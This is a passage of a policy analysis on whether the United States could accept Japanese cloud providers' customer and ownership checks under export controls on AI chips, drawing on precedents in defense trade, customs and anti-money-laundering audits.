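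Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments review the application. They can attach conditions to an approval, such as a limit on the computing power the data center may provide to companies from countries of concern. The data center must let US officials inspect it. Twice a year, it reports which chips it holds, how it uses their capacity and who its customers are.

The host government must also contact the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology will be safe and secure. Reviewers consider the country's export controls as well. But the assurances only support the application, which American officials judge for themselves. These officials can read the customer list, so they do not have to trust a foreign supervisor's opinion of the data center's customer checks.

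This would be a serious drawback for many providers. A Japanese company would have to give a foreign government the names of customers who might compete with American firms, and some of those customers would probably object.

The program's present status is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the program in January 2025. The bureau never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the regulations that implemented it. The 2024 version of the program presumably survives, but the bureau's introduction to the November rule does not mention it. No data center appears to have obtained the status. The bureau has also withdrawn status granted under the older version of the program, which covers other kinds of companies. In 2025 it withdrew the status of Samsung's and SK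 Hynix's chip factories in China, with 120 days' notice.

The bureau explained its reluctance to trust others in the AI Diffusion Rule, writing that exporting advanced AI technology carried some risk "even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with strong export controls. It had accepted that risk for other technologies four months earlier.

### When a partner's controls replace an American license

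In September 2024 the bureau introduced worldwide controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for making the most advanced transistors. It also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which waives the American license requirement for exports of these items to countries that have adopted equivalent controls on them.

An American company that wants to send a quantum computer to a laboratory in Osaka can check a table the bureau publishes. If the table lists Japan for that type of machine, the company can ship it without asking the bureau to approve the laboratory. The bureau judges each item separately, so a company may be able to ship quantum computers to a country without a license but still need one for a particular chipmaking tool. The first table listed fewer than ten countries, including Japan, Britain and several EU members.

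The United States gives up its chance to review the Osaka laboratory before the machine leaves because its main concern is that the machine will be re-exported to a country such as China, and Japanese officials would have to license that shipment under Japanese law. American law still applies to the machine in Japan, and the exporter still may not sell to organizations on the Entity List.

This is the American arrangement most like an equivalence decision in finance. It was relatively easy because the partners had largely agreed on what to control. Several had discussed the same technologies in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that decides by consensus and includes Russia. When the group could not agree on new controls, these partners adopted similar ones through their own laws.

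The exception does not cover AI chips or cloud services, but the bureau could copy its design. If Japan passed a law requiring data centers to check whether a customer's ultimate parent is Chinese, and to obtain a Japanese license before serving such a customer on a large scale, the United States could list Japan as equivalent for these licenses. Japanese officials would then make the licensing decision, including whether the customer is eligible. So far, the United States has been willing to share the eligibility decision only for goods that both countries control in much the same way.

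### Defense companies in Australia and Britain

In defense trade, the United States has spelled out more fully what it expects of a partner's system. A December 2023 law let the State Department waive most export licenses for Australia and Britain once it found that each had export controls "comparable" to American ones and had given the United States a similar exemption.

In April 2024 the department said that it could not yet make this finding. It made the finding in August, after Australia had changed its law, and the exemption, 22 CFR 126.7, took effect on September 1. Among other things, the new law made it an offense to supply controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The United States thus used the prospect of an exemption to get its partner to adopt stricter rules, which Verdier doubted that recognition could do. This worked because Australia badly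 wanted the exemption as part of its AUKUS defense partnership with the United States and Britain, and because the United States withheld it until the new law was in place.

Even after a favorable finding about the country's system, an Australian or British company must apply to its own government to become an "authorized user" before it can take part. That government vets the company, and the State Department makes its own checks before adding the name to an online system that American exporters consult. The two countries appear to have several hundred authorized users between them. American participants must register with the State Department.

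The exemption also requires the goods to stay within the three countries, and technologies on an exclusion list, including some for missiles, still need licenses. The Australian government nevertheless expected the exemption to cover more than 70 percent of the American defense exports to Australia that had needed a license.

The two-stage vetting would suit a first agreement on compute. Japan could examine a provider's customer checks and propose the provider to the United States, which would look for reasons to object. American officials would see only providers that had passed Japan's examination, and they could add information that Japan lacked, such as intelligence about a provider's owners. Japan would do most of the work, but the United States would still approve every provider.

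### Canada's register of defense companies

The United States has dropped the second stage for Canada. An older exemption lets American exporters send many unclassified defense goods to Canadian companies without a license if the buyer is registered with Canada's Controlled Goods Program. Canadian officials in that program assess each company and require it to screen employees who handle the goods. The United States does not keep its own list of approved Canadian companies, and exporters can rely on the Canadian register.

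In 1999 the United States sharply cut back the exemption because some goods sent to Canada had gone on to other countries without permission. It accepted Canadian vetting again and restored much of the exemption in 2001, but only after Canada had tightened its law and created the present registration system. That system gave a Canadian authority the power to register companies, inspect them and strike them off.

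Canada is an unusually favorable partner for the United States because their defense industries have been integrated since the Second World War, but it is still the best evidence that the United States will let another government vet companies for security purposes. The vetting covers a fairly small group of companies, which apply openly and want to stay on the register. A cloud customer may rent chips once and disappear, so this model would suit cloud providers better than their customers.

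### Trusted traders at customs

Customs agencies have the most experience of accepting each other's vetting. An Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) is a company, such as a manufacturer or freight carrier, that its national customs agency has judged trustworthy after examining its security. The World Customs Organization adopted common standards for AEO programs in 2005. The American program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), has more than 11,000 members.

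When the United States considers recognizing another country's program, its customs agency follows four steps:

1. The two agencies compare their requirements side by side.
2. Their officials visit companies together to see how the other agency carries out its inspections.
3. They sign an arrangement if both are satisfied.
4. They work out procedures for exchanging data and giving each other's members the benefits.

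Comparing legal texts can't replace the visits. An American official who walks through a Japanese warehouse with a Japanese inspector can see which locks the inspector tries and which records the inspector asks for. The US drug regulator learned about European inspectors in much the same way.

Once an arrangement is working, the agencies tell each other which companies are members and which have lost their status. Under the 2012 arrangement between the United States and the EU, the two sides exchange companies' names, addresses, identification numbers and dates of approval. European companies must first consent. The importing country's software uses this information to lower the risk score of a member's shipments, which should mean fewer inspections. The importing country's agency can also skip its own visit to the foreign company's premises, since its partner has already been there.

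The United States has recognized Japan's program since 2009 and Singapore's since 2014, and Japan and Singapore have recognized each other's since 2011. The three known countries in the cloud example therefore already accept one another's vetting of companies when deciding which shipping containers to open.

These arrangements have spread, though less widely than the programs themselves. In 2020 the World Customs Organization counted 97 AEO programs, 87 bilateral recognition arrangements and four regional ones. If every program had recognized every other, there would have been 4,656 bilateral arrangements (97 × 96 ÷ 2), so about 2 percent of the possible total existed. Each pair of agencies has to do its own comparison and visits, and many pairs trade too little to justify the work.

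It is harder to show that companies receive the promised benefits. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined CTPAT in 2017 and found that members' shipments did not consistently face fewer inspections or shorter delays than other companies' shipments. Customs officials then discovered errors in their data and could not say whether members had received the benefits. That review covered all CTPAT members, and isolating what a Japanese company gained from American recognition would be even harder. The European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that EU countries were applying their shared program unevenly.

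A cloud provider would notice more quickly whether recognition helped, because it would know whether it still had to verify the customer again. But an agreement that promised only to "take into account" a Japanese check could have the same weakness as a lower risk score, because the American provider's compliance staff might consider the check and still repeat it.

### How much judgment the accepting state gives up

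The table ranks the arrangements by how much judgment the accepting state gives up, from least to most.

| Arrangement | Who examines the foreign company | What the accepting state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Data-center validated end users** | US officials, with assurances from the host government | Approval of each data center, sight of its customer list, inspections |
| **UAE approved entities** | US officials | Approval of each company, though it admitted UAE government agencies as a group |
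| **Australia and UK defense trade** | The home government, then the US State Department | The final decision on each company, and licenses for excluded technologies |
| **Trusted traders** | The home customs agency | The right to inspect any shipment |
| **Canadian defense trade** | The Canadian government | Licenses for excluded goods |
| **License Exception IEC** | No government has to examine the buyer before export | Bans on particular users, and the choice of items and countries |

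The order of the last three is debatable. Customs agencies accept their partners' findings about companies as fully as the United States accepts Canada's, but they risk less because an officer can still open a suspicious container at the border. A defense exporter that sends technical drawings to the wrong company can't get the secrets back. License Exception IEC comes last because the United States relies on the partner's export controls without asking it to vouch for any particular buyer.

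Renting out compute resembles customs because the provider can cut off a customer's access, but it also resembles defense trade because the provider can't take back a model the customer has already trained. If the US government accepted Japanese checks on cloud customers, it might therefore treat a small rental the way customs rules treat a shipping container, and a rental of 1,000 H200 chips the way defense trade rules treat technical drawings.

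In the last four arrangements, the partner had its own law or official program, and officials running it, before the United States relied on them. Japan has both for trusted traders and quantum computer exports, but not for cloud providers' customers. For now, the United States could therefore only approve Japanese providers one at a time, as it does with companies in the UAE.

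## What would two states' cloud checks need to have in common?

Two states' checks need to establish the same facts about a customer, but they can use different documents and software and lead to different decisions about whether to serve the customer. A state that accepts another's checks would have to specify which facts it requires and how it would know that a foreign provider had established them. The United States would need to do this whether it judged Japan's rules as a whole or approved Japanese providers one at a time, as it does with companies in the UAE.

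What two states' checks need to have in common depends on what the accepting state wants them for, so recognition can work in one direction but not the other. The 2024 draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security would have required American providers to verify only their foreign customers. A Japanese provider that asked an American competitor for its file on an Ohio company might therefore have received an unverified name and email address.

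In the test below, the United States is the accepting state, and its reason for checking is the November 2026 rule on data centers abroad. A state worried about hackers would need different entries for size and ownership.

| Element | Result the foreign check must achieve | Evidence | How far the rules can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Providers and resellers** | The check reaches the company that will use the chips | Legal definitions, reseller contracts | Definitions can differ if they leave out no intermediary |
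| **Size threshold** | Every customer that the accepting state's rule covers gets a check | The threshold, converted into TPP | It can be lower but not higher |
| **Identity** | The customer exists and is the company named in the contract | Dated register entry with a registration number | Documents and methods can differ |
| **Ownership** | The file names each company up to the ultimate parent and locates its headquarters | Share registers and accounts, with gaps marked | The facts recorded must match |
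| **People acting for the customer** | The person placing the order is real and can bind the company | Identity check at an agreed level of assurance, proof of authority | Methods can differ |
| **Renewal** | The findings are still true when another provider uses them | Date of the last check, duty to report changes | Intervals can differ if the relying provider can ask for an update |
| **Records** | An investigator can reconstruct the check later | Evidence, methods, results and unresolved doubts | Periods can differ if the relying provider keeps a copy |
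| **Supervision** | Someone independent tests whether the checks work | Inspection findings, failure rates | The type of body can differ |
| **Penalties** | A dishonest check costs a provider more than it earns | Penalties that authorities have actually imposed | Amounts can differ |

### Where differences do little harm

A lower threshold in Japan would not be a problem for the United States, but a higher one would. If Japan checked only customers with more than 20,000,000 TPP, there would be no file on the company that wants 1,000 H200s (15,832,000 TPP).

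Methods of proving identity can vary widely. The 2024 draft let each provider use documents, other sources or both, as long as its procedures produced a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It required providers to collect at least a name, an address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Recognition would also require a company registration number, which is not on that list, so that a second provider could confirm that the file describes the same company and not another with a similar name.

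The draft was more useful on records, because it required a provider to describe the evidence, the steps it took to verify the customer and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. A relying provider would probably learn most from the discrepancies, since they show where the investigator had doubts. The provider had to keep these records for only two years after the customer last used or closed the account, whereas American export rules generally require five. The US provider could handle the difference by copying the records at the start.

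The annual review in the draft is easy to misread, because it would have covered providers' verification programs, which can be up to date while the customer files are years old. Exporters have asked for a fixed period during which they can rely on an earlier check. The US-China Business Council's *Affiliates Rule Comment* (2025) proposed 365 days for companies that had done commercially reasonable due diligence on ownership. A year seems acceptable for a small account, but for a large order the provider should check the register again before it releases the chips.

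The draft would also have made each provider report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer in the past year, and what it then did. An accepting state could ask for the same figure as evidence of supervision. If a provider with thousands of foreign customers reported no failures, that would suggest it was not checking carefully, though it could also have been very lucky.

Penalties need to be large relative to the business at stake. A provider that rents 1,000 H200s to one customer at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour earns $72,000 a day. A maximum fine of $100,000 would be less than a day and a half of revenue from that customer.

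### Why ownership facts have to match

Different ownership rules can give different answers about the same company even when every investigator is honest and competent. For example, a Singaporean founder might own 40 percent of a company in Singapore, while three unrelated Chinese companies, all on the US Entity List, own 20 percent each.

A check for beneficial owners with at least 25 percent would identify only the founder. A search for an ultimate parent would probably find none, because no shareholder has a majority. The company would then count as headquartered in Singapore, and the November rule's license requirement would not apply. But JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) describes another rule, which the bureau issued in September 2025. That rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they together own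 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. The three stakes total 60 percent, so the Singapore company would face the same restrictions as its Chinese shareholders.

The bureau suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and its present status is unclear. The rule's method of counting followed the Treasury's long-standing approach to sanctions, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks. A Japanese file that named only the founder would be accurate but would omit the fact that mattered most to an American official.

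The investigator should therefore record the shareholdings themselves and let each state apply its own percentages. There has to be a minimum stake to record, because a listed company can have thousands of shareholders. Five percent would be practical, since Japan, Singapore and the United States all make investors in listed companies disclose stakes of about that size. Eleven Entity List companies with 4.9 percent each could hold a majority without being recorded, but that would take a lot of effort to arrange.

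The file should also show how much of the company's ownership the investigator could not trace. If listed companies own 40 percent and the owners of another 15 percent are unknown, the listed share could be as high as 55 percent, so the US provider can't rule out a listed majority. If only 5 percent is unknown, the listed share is at most 45 percent and the company passes that test. A file that recorded only "no listed majority owner found" would not distinguish between the two cases.

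### What if Japan never collected the information?

A serious objection to accepting existing files is that a test based on a customer's ultimate parent may require facts that the verifying state had no reason to gather. A Japanese provider that rents out ordinary servers may know nothing about its customers' shareholders. Even a provider with H200s may have traced the ownership of only its largest customers, since the November rule does not require a license for the small ones.

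The objection is weaker for files that providers create in future. Japan could require the ownership record described above, or providers could collect it voluntarily to get certified. The record would cost more than Japan could justify for its own purposes, but it could serve several accepting states, whereas a separate American questionnaire would serve only the United States.

Some owners would remain hidden whatever Japan required. The US-China Business Council complained that ownership information is often incomplete or unobtainable in places with limited disclosure, and that American firms respond by pausing or ending harmless business. The bureau itself has referred to "opaque ownership structures", as quoted by Kharon. But a company register that is closed to a Japanese investigator is usually closed to an American one too, so a second search would probably also fail. The United States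 does have intelligence, which it can use when deciding whether to grant a license, without asking the US provider to repeat the check.

### Same customer, different answer

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips in a data center near Osaka. According to Benzinga's account, the chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure the year before. Datasection rented the capacity to one major customer through a "third-party structure". The arrangement broke no rules at the time, as the OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) acknowledges.

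A similar arrangement would now need an American license if it involved more than about 330 B200s. Even the legality of older arrangements is in dispute, because the November rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about them. Japan and the United States need not disagree about who Tencent is, but the United States objected to it as a customer and Japan did not.

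If the United States accepted Japan's approved customers, it would in effect adopt Japanese policy toward Tencent. If it accepted only the finding that Tencent was the user, it could still refuse or require a license, and Japan would not have to adopt American lists. This solves most of the conflict over eligibility, provided that the check identifies the real user, here Tencent, and not just the third party in the middle.

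Facts are harder to separate from decisions when it comes to headquarters. If a company is registered and has a small office in Singapore, but its chief executive and most of its engineers are in Shenzhen, a Japanese investigator could reasonably call it a Singapore company while an American official called it Chinese. The file should therefore record where the company is registered, where its senior managers work and where its board meets. American officials can then apply their own definition.

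Providers also have to screen customers again in each state. Different Chinese names often have the same spelling in Roman letters, so a provider that receives only a romanized name may get dozens of false matches on an American list. It may also miss a true match because the list uses another spelling. Including names in their original script in the file would prevent much of this.

The states would need to handle refusals according to their cause. If the US provider rejects a customer because its registration papers are forged, the Japanese finding is wrong and the Japanese provider must be told. If the US provider rejects the customer because it is on an American list, the Japanese finding is still correct, and the United States could withhold its reasons.

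Recognition would still be politically difficult, because Japanese providers would be collecting facts that American officials might use to turn away the providers' own customers. Separating identity from eligibility means Japan need not agree with an American refusal, but it would still be helping to make that refusal possible. Some governments have resisted this kind of role. The EU's blocking statute, for example, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

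### Three contracts of 5,000,000 TPP

A customer can also avoid attention by keeping each order small. Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai rents 5,000,000 TPP, or about 315 H200s, from each of three unrelated providers in Japan, Malaysia and Germany. Each provider sees an order below the American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, although the three orders total 15,000,000.

Heim and colleagues were not very worried about customers splitting work among providers to evade checks. They assumed a threshold slightly above the computation used for the largest existing models, and a next generation that would need about ten times as much. An evader would then have to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few companies could supply even one piece. The November threshold is far lower. Many more data centers can supply a few hundred H200s than can supply tens of thousands, and a customer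 that wants 1,000 needs only two such data centers. Training one model across distant sites is awkward because the chips must constantly exchange results, but separate copies of a finished model can easily run at different sites, and the bureau is worried about that use too.

To detect the three contracts, someone would have to bring together the following information from each provider:

- an identifier for the customer's ultimate parent, since the customer may use a different subsidiary for each contract
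- the capacity rented, in TPP
- the start and end dates, because contracts that run one after another never exceed 5,000,000 TPP at any moment
- the location of the chips, and whether the data center is linked to others

The parent's identifier is the weak point. If one provider fails to find the parent, the total anyone can see is 10,000,000 TPP, which is below the threshold. If each provider finds the parent 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will find it in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent of cases, so more than a quarter of such customers would go unnoticed. Recognition could help a little, because providers that rely on the same finding would use the same identifier.

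Providers would also have to start reporting contracts well below 12,000,000 TPP. If they reported every contract of 4,000,000 or more, they would catch this customer, but another could use four contracts just under the limit. With a limit of 1,000,000, an evader would need at least 13 contracts. That limit equals only about 63 H200s, or eight servers, so providers would report many ordinary businesses.

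Heim and colleagues suggest elsewhere that, to protect privacy, providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would not work for split contracts, because none of the three providers has such grounds until it knows about the other two. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers exchange data in a form that protects confidentiality. One way would be to replace the parent's Legal Entity Identifier with a code computed from it, so that a matching service could add up contracts without seeing names. The providers would need to include a secret key that the matching service did not have, because otherwise anyone could identify the parent by computing the codes for all three million or so identifiers and comparing them.

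Antitrust law is an obstacle here too, and Egan and Heim suggest that legislation could protect such sharing. They also hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their owners would make disguised customers easier to find. But the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025, so a Delaware subsidiary is now harder to connect to its parent than they expected.

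Adding up a parent company's contracts would not by itself show a breach, since the November rule adds sites together only if they are linked. States would have to agree that the relevant figure is each parent company's total before they built a system to calculate it.

### The result for the Singapore company

Japan fails the test as a country because it has no general identification rule, and therefore no supervision or penalties to enforce one. The US provider can still use the Japanese file as evidence, but it would get no legal credit for doing so and would remain responsible for its own due diligence.

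In this hypothetical case, the US provider would serve the company from a data center in Malaysia, where the November rule applies, and the Japanese provider traced the company's ownership before renting out its own chips.

| Part of the Japanese file | What the US provider could do |
|---|---|
| **Name, registration number, address and directors** | Use them after comparing them with the current register |
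| **Identity of the person placing the order** | Use it if the same person is ordering, but confirm the authority to sign this contract |
| **Ownership chain** | Use it as a map, review the documents and investigate any gaps |
| **Location of the parent's headquarters** | Use the recorded facts and apply the American definition |
| **Screening** | Repeat it against American lists |
| **Purpose of the rental** | Ask the company again |
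| **Monitoring** | Do all of it |

The US provider would avoid most of the work of identifying the company and much of the search for its owners, but it would have to repeat everything that depends on American law or on this particular order. If the Japanese provider had checked only the direct customer, the US provider would avoid only a few register searches and have to trace the owners from the beginning. If the chips were in Virginia, outside the November rule, the US provider could use as much of the file as it liked.

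The provider's next step depends on where the ownership chain ends. If the ultimate parent is headquartered in Singapore or Paris, the November rule does not require a license for the customer's remote access. If the chain ends at a company whose owners nobody can identify, the provider would be unwise to release the chips. If the parent is headquartered in Shanghai, the provider must obtain a license or offer at most 757 chips.

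The company might then rent only 700. If it already rented 400 H200s in Osaka, it would have 17,415,200 TPP in total, well above the threshold, and neither provider would need a license as long as the two sites were not linked. The US provider would not learn about the Osaka chips from an identity file, however thorough, unless the file also listed how many chips the customer was renting.

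## How could a state audit checks that it did not make?

Even if Japan required cloud providers to trace their customers' owners, American officials could not learn from the text of the law what a provider in Osaka does when a customer hides its Chinese parent. The best evidence on how far practice can differ from written rules comes from three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. Their researchers posed as customers and asked thousands of firms for something that international standards forbid.

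### Shopping for an anonymous company

Their project, Global Shell Games, tested company-formation agents, which set up and sell companies. Under FATF's anti-money-laundering standards, the authorities must be able to trace every company to its real owner, so an agent should find out who its customer is. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. In the first round, around 2010 and 2011, the researchers found 3,773 agents through internet searches, nearly half of them in the United States, and sent them 7,146 emails from 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked which identity documents he would need to send.

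About 60 percent of the emails got no answer. In 616 of the 2,781 replies (22 percent), the agent offered a company without requiring any photo identification. Another 747 agents refused the business, and the rest asked for a copy of a passport or similar document. About half of those who asked wanted the copy certified.

An agent who did not reply may have been suspicious or may never answer foreign emails. The researchers therefore calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company. The number was more than 25 in offshore tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. American agents rarely replied, but 274 of the 660 who did asked for no identification. A state that had chosen its partners by reputation would have trusted countries where untraceable companies were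 easier to get.

The American result needs careful interpretation because the United States did not regulate these agents, and many of them ignored an international standard without breaking any domestic rule. Compliance was also somewhat related to countries' written laws. Findley and colleagues scored financial transparency laws as they stood in 2010, and the scores accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how well agents complied.

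The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made agents more careful. The customers in the original report, *Global Shell Games*, included would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that agents replied less often to customers who posed a corruption risk, but were also less likely to ask them for proper identification. An offer to pay extra also reduced compliance.

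*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) tested whether reminding agents of the rules made them more likely to comply. Some emails cited the FATF standard, some added that violations could lead to penalties, and others appealed to the agent's wish to do the right thing. None of these significantly increased full compliance worldwide. Agents in tax havens asked for certified identification in 36.5 percent of cases, compared with 13.3 percent in OECD countries and 9.6 percent in developing countries. This is probably because rich countries had spent years threatening the havens with blacklists while giving less attention to their own agents.

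A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers had searched for agents more thoroughly the second time, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Several governments had created public registers of company owners between the rounds, but the results show no sign that this made agents more careful.

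### The same test on banks

Banks are a better comparison for a regulated cloud industry, because supervisors inspect banks' customer checks. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for shell companies. This time they used real companies because, as they explained in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), a written lie to a bank can be a crime. They incorporated the companies in places with different reputations, among them New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Papua New Guinea, and wrote only true statements about them. They sent about 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks and got replies to 22.7 percent. Across the emails, they varied the company's home country and its stated turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

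Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, and 116 scholars surveyed beforehand expected large differences, but the banks hardly distinguished between customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes the banks somewhat more favorably, as "moderately responsive to risk", but calls the effects small. Turnover made no difference either, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly took risks for profit. The researchers suspect that staff followed a standard routine for every new account.

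A compute provider could easily develop the same habit and send one form to both a bakery in Osaka and a week-old company that wants 1,000 H200s, and its files would still look complete. The bank experiment also shows that a complete file can be useless. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the company's owner, so any representative's passport might have been enough. An auditor who checked only that a passport was on file would have passed such a bank.

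### How FATF grades a country

FATF has the most developed system for judging whether countries enforce their rules on customer checks. Experts from other governments evaluate each country and give it two sets of ratings. Forty ratings, from non-compliant to compliant, cover its laws and institutions. Another eleven, from low to high, cover their effectiveness in achieving results such as keeping criminals from hiding behind companies.

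The country being evaluated sends the assessors details of its laws at least seven months before they visit and evidence of results about four months before. In its procedures, FATF suggests a visit of 13 to 16 working days, with nine or ten for meetings. The country drafts the program, but the assessors can ask for more meetings and can meet companies without a government official present. The country then comments on drafts of the report before FATF's members discuss it.

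After publication, the country reports on its progress, more often if its ratings were poor. FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. By 2022 it had listed more than 80, and more than 60 of them had made the changes it wanted and left the list.

FATF (2022) compared the two sets of ratings for 120 countries, and the gap was wide.

| | Satisfactory laws | Effective in practice |
|---|---|---|
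| **All areas, all 120 countries** | 76% | 21% |
| **All areas, FATF members** | 85% | 43% |
| **All areas, other countries** | 73% | 14% |
| **Transparency of company ownership, all countries** | 52% | 9% |

Part of this gap comes from how FATF counted. It updated the ratings for laws when a country passed new ones after its evaluation, but it left the effectiveness ratings as they were in the original report. A country that had improved both its laws and its enforcement would get credit only for the laws. But this can hardly explain a gap as large as 52 against 9 percent.

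FATF's own leaders have criticized it harshly. Findley and colleagues quote Marcus Pleyer, then its president, who complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach". They also quote David Lewis, then its executive secretary, who spoke in 2019 of a "100% failure rate" in the measures expected of banks. FATF's ministers conceded in the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022) that not all countries had achieved effectiveness.

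A more basic criticism is that the ratings are a poor guide to what companies do. Allred and colleagues compared countries' grades on three relevant recommendations with the behavior of agents in those countries. Grades on two of the recommendations did not predict that behavior, and grades on the third explained less than 4 percent of the variation in it. The grades came from a round of evaluations before FATF began to rate effectiveness separately in 2013, so the newer ratings may predict behavior better. But FATF still does not audit individual firms, and its assessors learn about practice largely from documents and interviews with the people they are assessing.

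FATF has responded by evaluating countries more often and pressing them harder afterward. Its methodology sets a six-year cycle for the current round, down from an average of ten years. Its revised procedures give countries three years to correct their deficiencies, after which they automatically face measures that can include public criticism. These changes should make the ratings more current, but they add no direct test of companies.

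Applied to cloud customer checks, country ratings of this kind could identify states whose supervision is clearly too weak, and they would be the natural basis for proposals to certify whole states. But a US provider could not learn from them whether a particular company in Osaka had traced its customer's owners, so an accepting state would need evidence drawn more directly from companies' customer records.

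### Inspecting alongside the foreign supervisor

The easiest first step is to review the foreign supervisor's own record. American officials could ask how many providers it inspected last year, how many of its staff can trace a chain of shareholders, what faults it found and what penalties followed. A supervisor that reports no faults should raise suspicion, as would a provider that never reported a failed check. This kind of review is limited because it relies on the supervisor's account of itself.

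A joint inspection tests that account. The Japanese official would lead the visit and the American official would watch, because only Japanese law can compel a Japanese provider to open its records. American drug regulators and customs officers already learn about their foreign counterparts this way, and members of the Common Criteria and eIDAS also review one another.

Watching an inspection has limited value if the American and Japanese officials never have to record their own judgments. They could each read the same 30 customer files separately, list the ones they would fail, and compare lists. If they agreed on 29 files, the American side could reasonably rely on Japanese inspection reports for the next year or two. If they agreed on only 20, they would have learned with little effort that the two countries apply different standards for an adequate check, and they could use the ten disputed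 files to see where those standards differ.

### How many files to open

No inspector can read every file, so the usual method is to pick some at random. Suppose that 5 percent of a provider's files are faulty. Each file picked has a 95 percent chance of being sound, so the chance of finding no fault in *n* files is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 files, this is 0.0485, or just under 5 percent. Finding no fault in 59 files therefore rules out a fault rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a provider with that many faulty files would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20.

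Ruling out a fault rate of 1 percent takes 299 files, since 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. The number of files depends very little on how many customers the provider has, as long as it has many more customers than there are files in the sample. If retracing each customer costs $200, the invented figure from the earlier example, 59 files cost $11,800 and 299 cost $59,800. The inspector must also decide in advance what happens if one file is faulty. Ruling out a 5 percent fault rate while allowing for a single fault takes 93 files instead of 59.

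Samples of these sizes are good at detecting carelessness, which affects many files, but much less useful against deliberate evaders, who are few. Say the Osaka provider has 2,000 customers and three of them are Chinese-owned companies posing as Singaporean, a fault rate of 0.15 percent. A random sample of 59 files has about an 8.6 percent chance of including at least one of the three, and a sample of 299 has about a 38 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to open 1,263 files, nearly two-thirds of the total.

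An inspector who opens a false file may also fail to notice the problem, because the evader prepared those documents to deceive an investigator. If inspectors recognize a false file half the time, the chance of catching any of the three with a sample of 59 falls to about 4 percent.

The inspector can do much better than a purely random sample. Most providers have few large customers, and only a large customer can breach the November rule. If 40 of the 2,000 customers rent more than about 63 H200s each (1,000,000 TPP), the inspector can open all 40 files and take a random 59 from the rest. Newly registered companies, resellers and customers with untraceable shareholders also deserve a closer look. The inspector has to keep the results for these hand-picked files separate from the random ones, because they don't measure the provider's general fault rate.

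All of this assumes that the list of customers is complete. A dishonest provider would leave off the customers it wanted to hide. But an inspector in a data center can compare the list with the chips in use. If the data center has 4,000 H200s in use and the contracts on the list account for 3,200, the provider has to explain who is using the other 800. That is more than the 757 that the November rule allows without a license.

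### Sending in a false customer

A test customer solves the problem that makes file sampling fail, which is that the auditor doesn't know the truth about the customer. If an inspector's own shell company has a Shanghai parent and the provider records it as Singaporean, the check has failed under any definition of "robust".

An auditor could test compute providers by copying the design of the bank experiment. The auditor would set up two companies in Singapore, one with a parent in Paris and one with a parent in Shanghai, and have both ask for 800 H200s in the same words. If a provider asked both companies the same superficial questions, it would not be looking for what the American rule requires.

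Governments have used such tests on their own agencies. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a company and obtained a genuine license for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. They withdrew a similar application in Maryland after state officials told them to expect a site visit. The test exposed a weakness in the federal procedure and suggested site visits as a remedy.

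The sampling arithmetic applies here too. If providers stop all 59 of 59 test customers, they probably miss fewer than 5 percent of similar customers. But any provider would notice 59 odd inquiries. Findley and colleagues waited at least three months between approaches to the same firm to avoid detection. At that interval, an auditor could approach each of 20 providers three times in a little over six months. The 60 results would be enough to judge a country's providers as a group, but not any one of them.

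A test that involves a large order is also harder to stage than an email about a shell company, because sales staff will want to discuss technical needs and see proof that the customer can pay. Allred and colleagues defended their deception partly by pointing out that each reply took an agent only five to ten minutes and that they had removed the firms' names from the data. Neither defence applies to an audit, which would take up much more of the provider's time and is meant to identify providers that fail.

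They stopped once an agent stated what documents it needed. In an earlier study, Sharman had continued to the final step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements along the way. But a cloud provider may leave its most serious checks until just before it signs a contract for 1,000 chips, so a fair test would have to continue until then.

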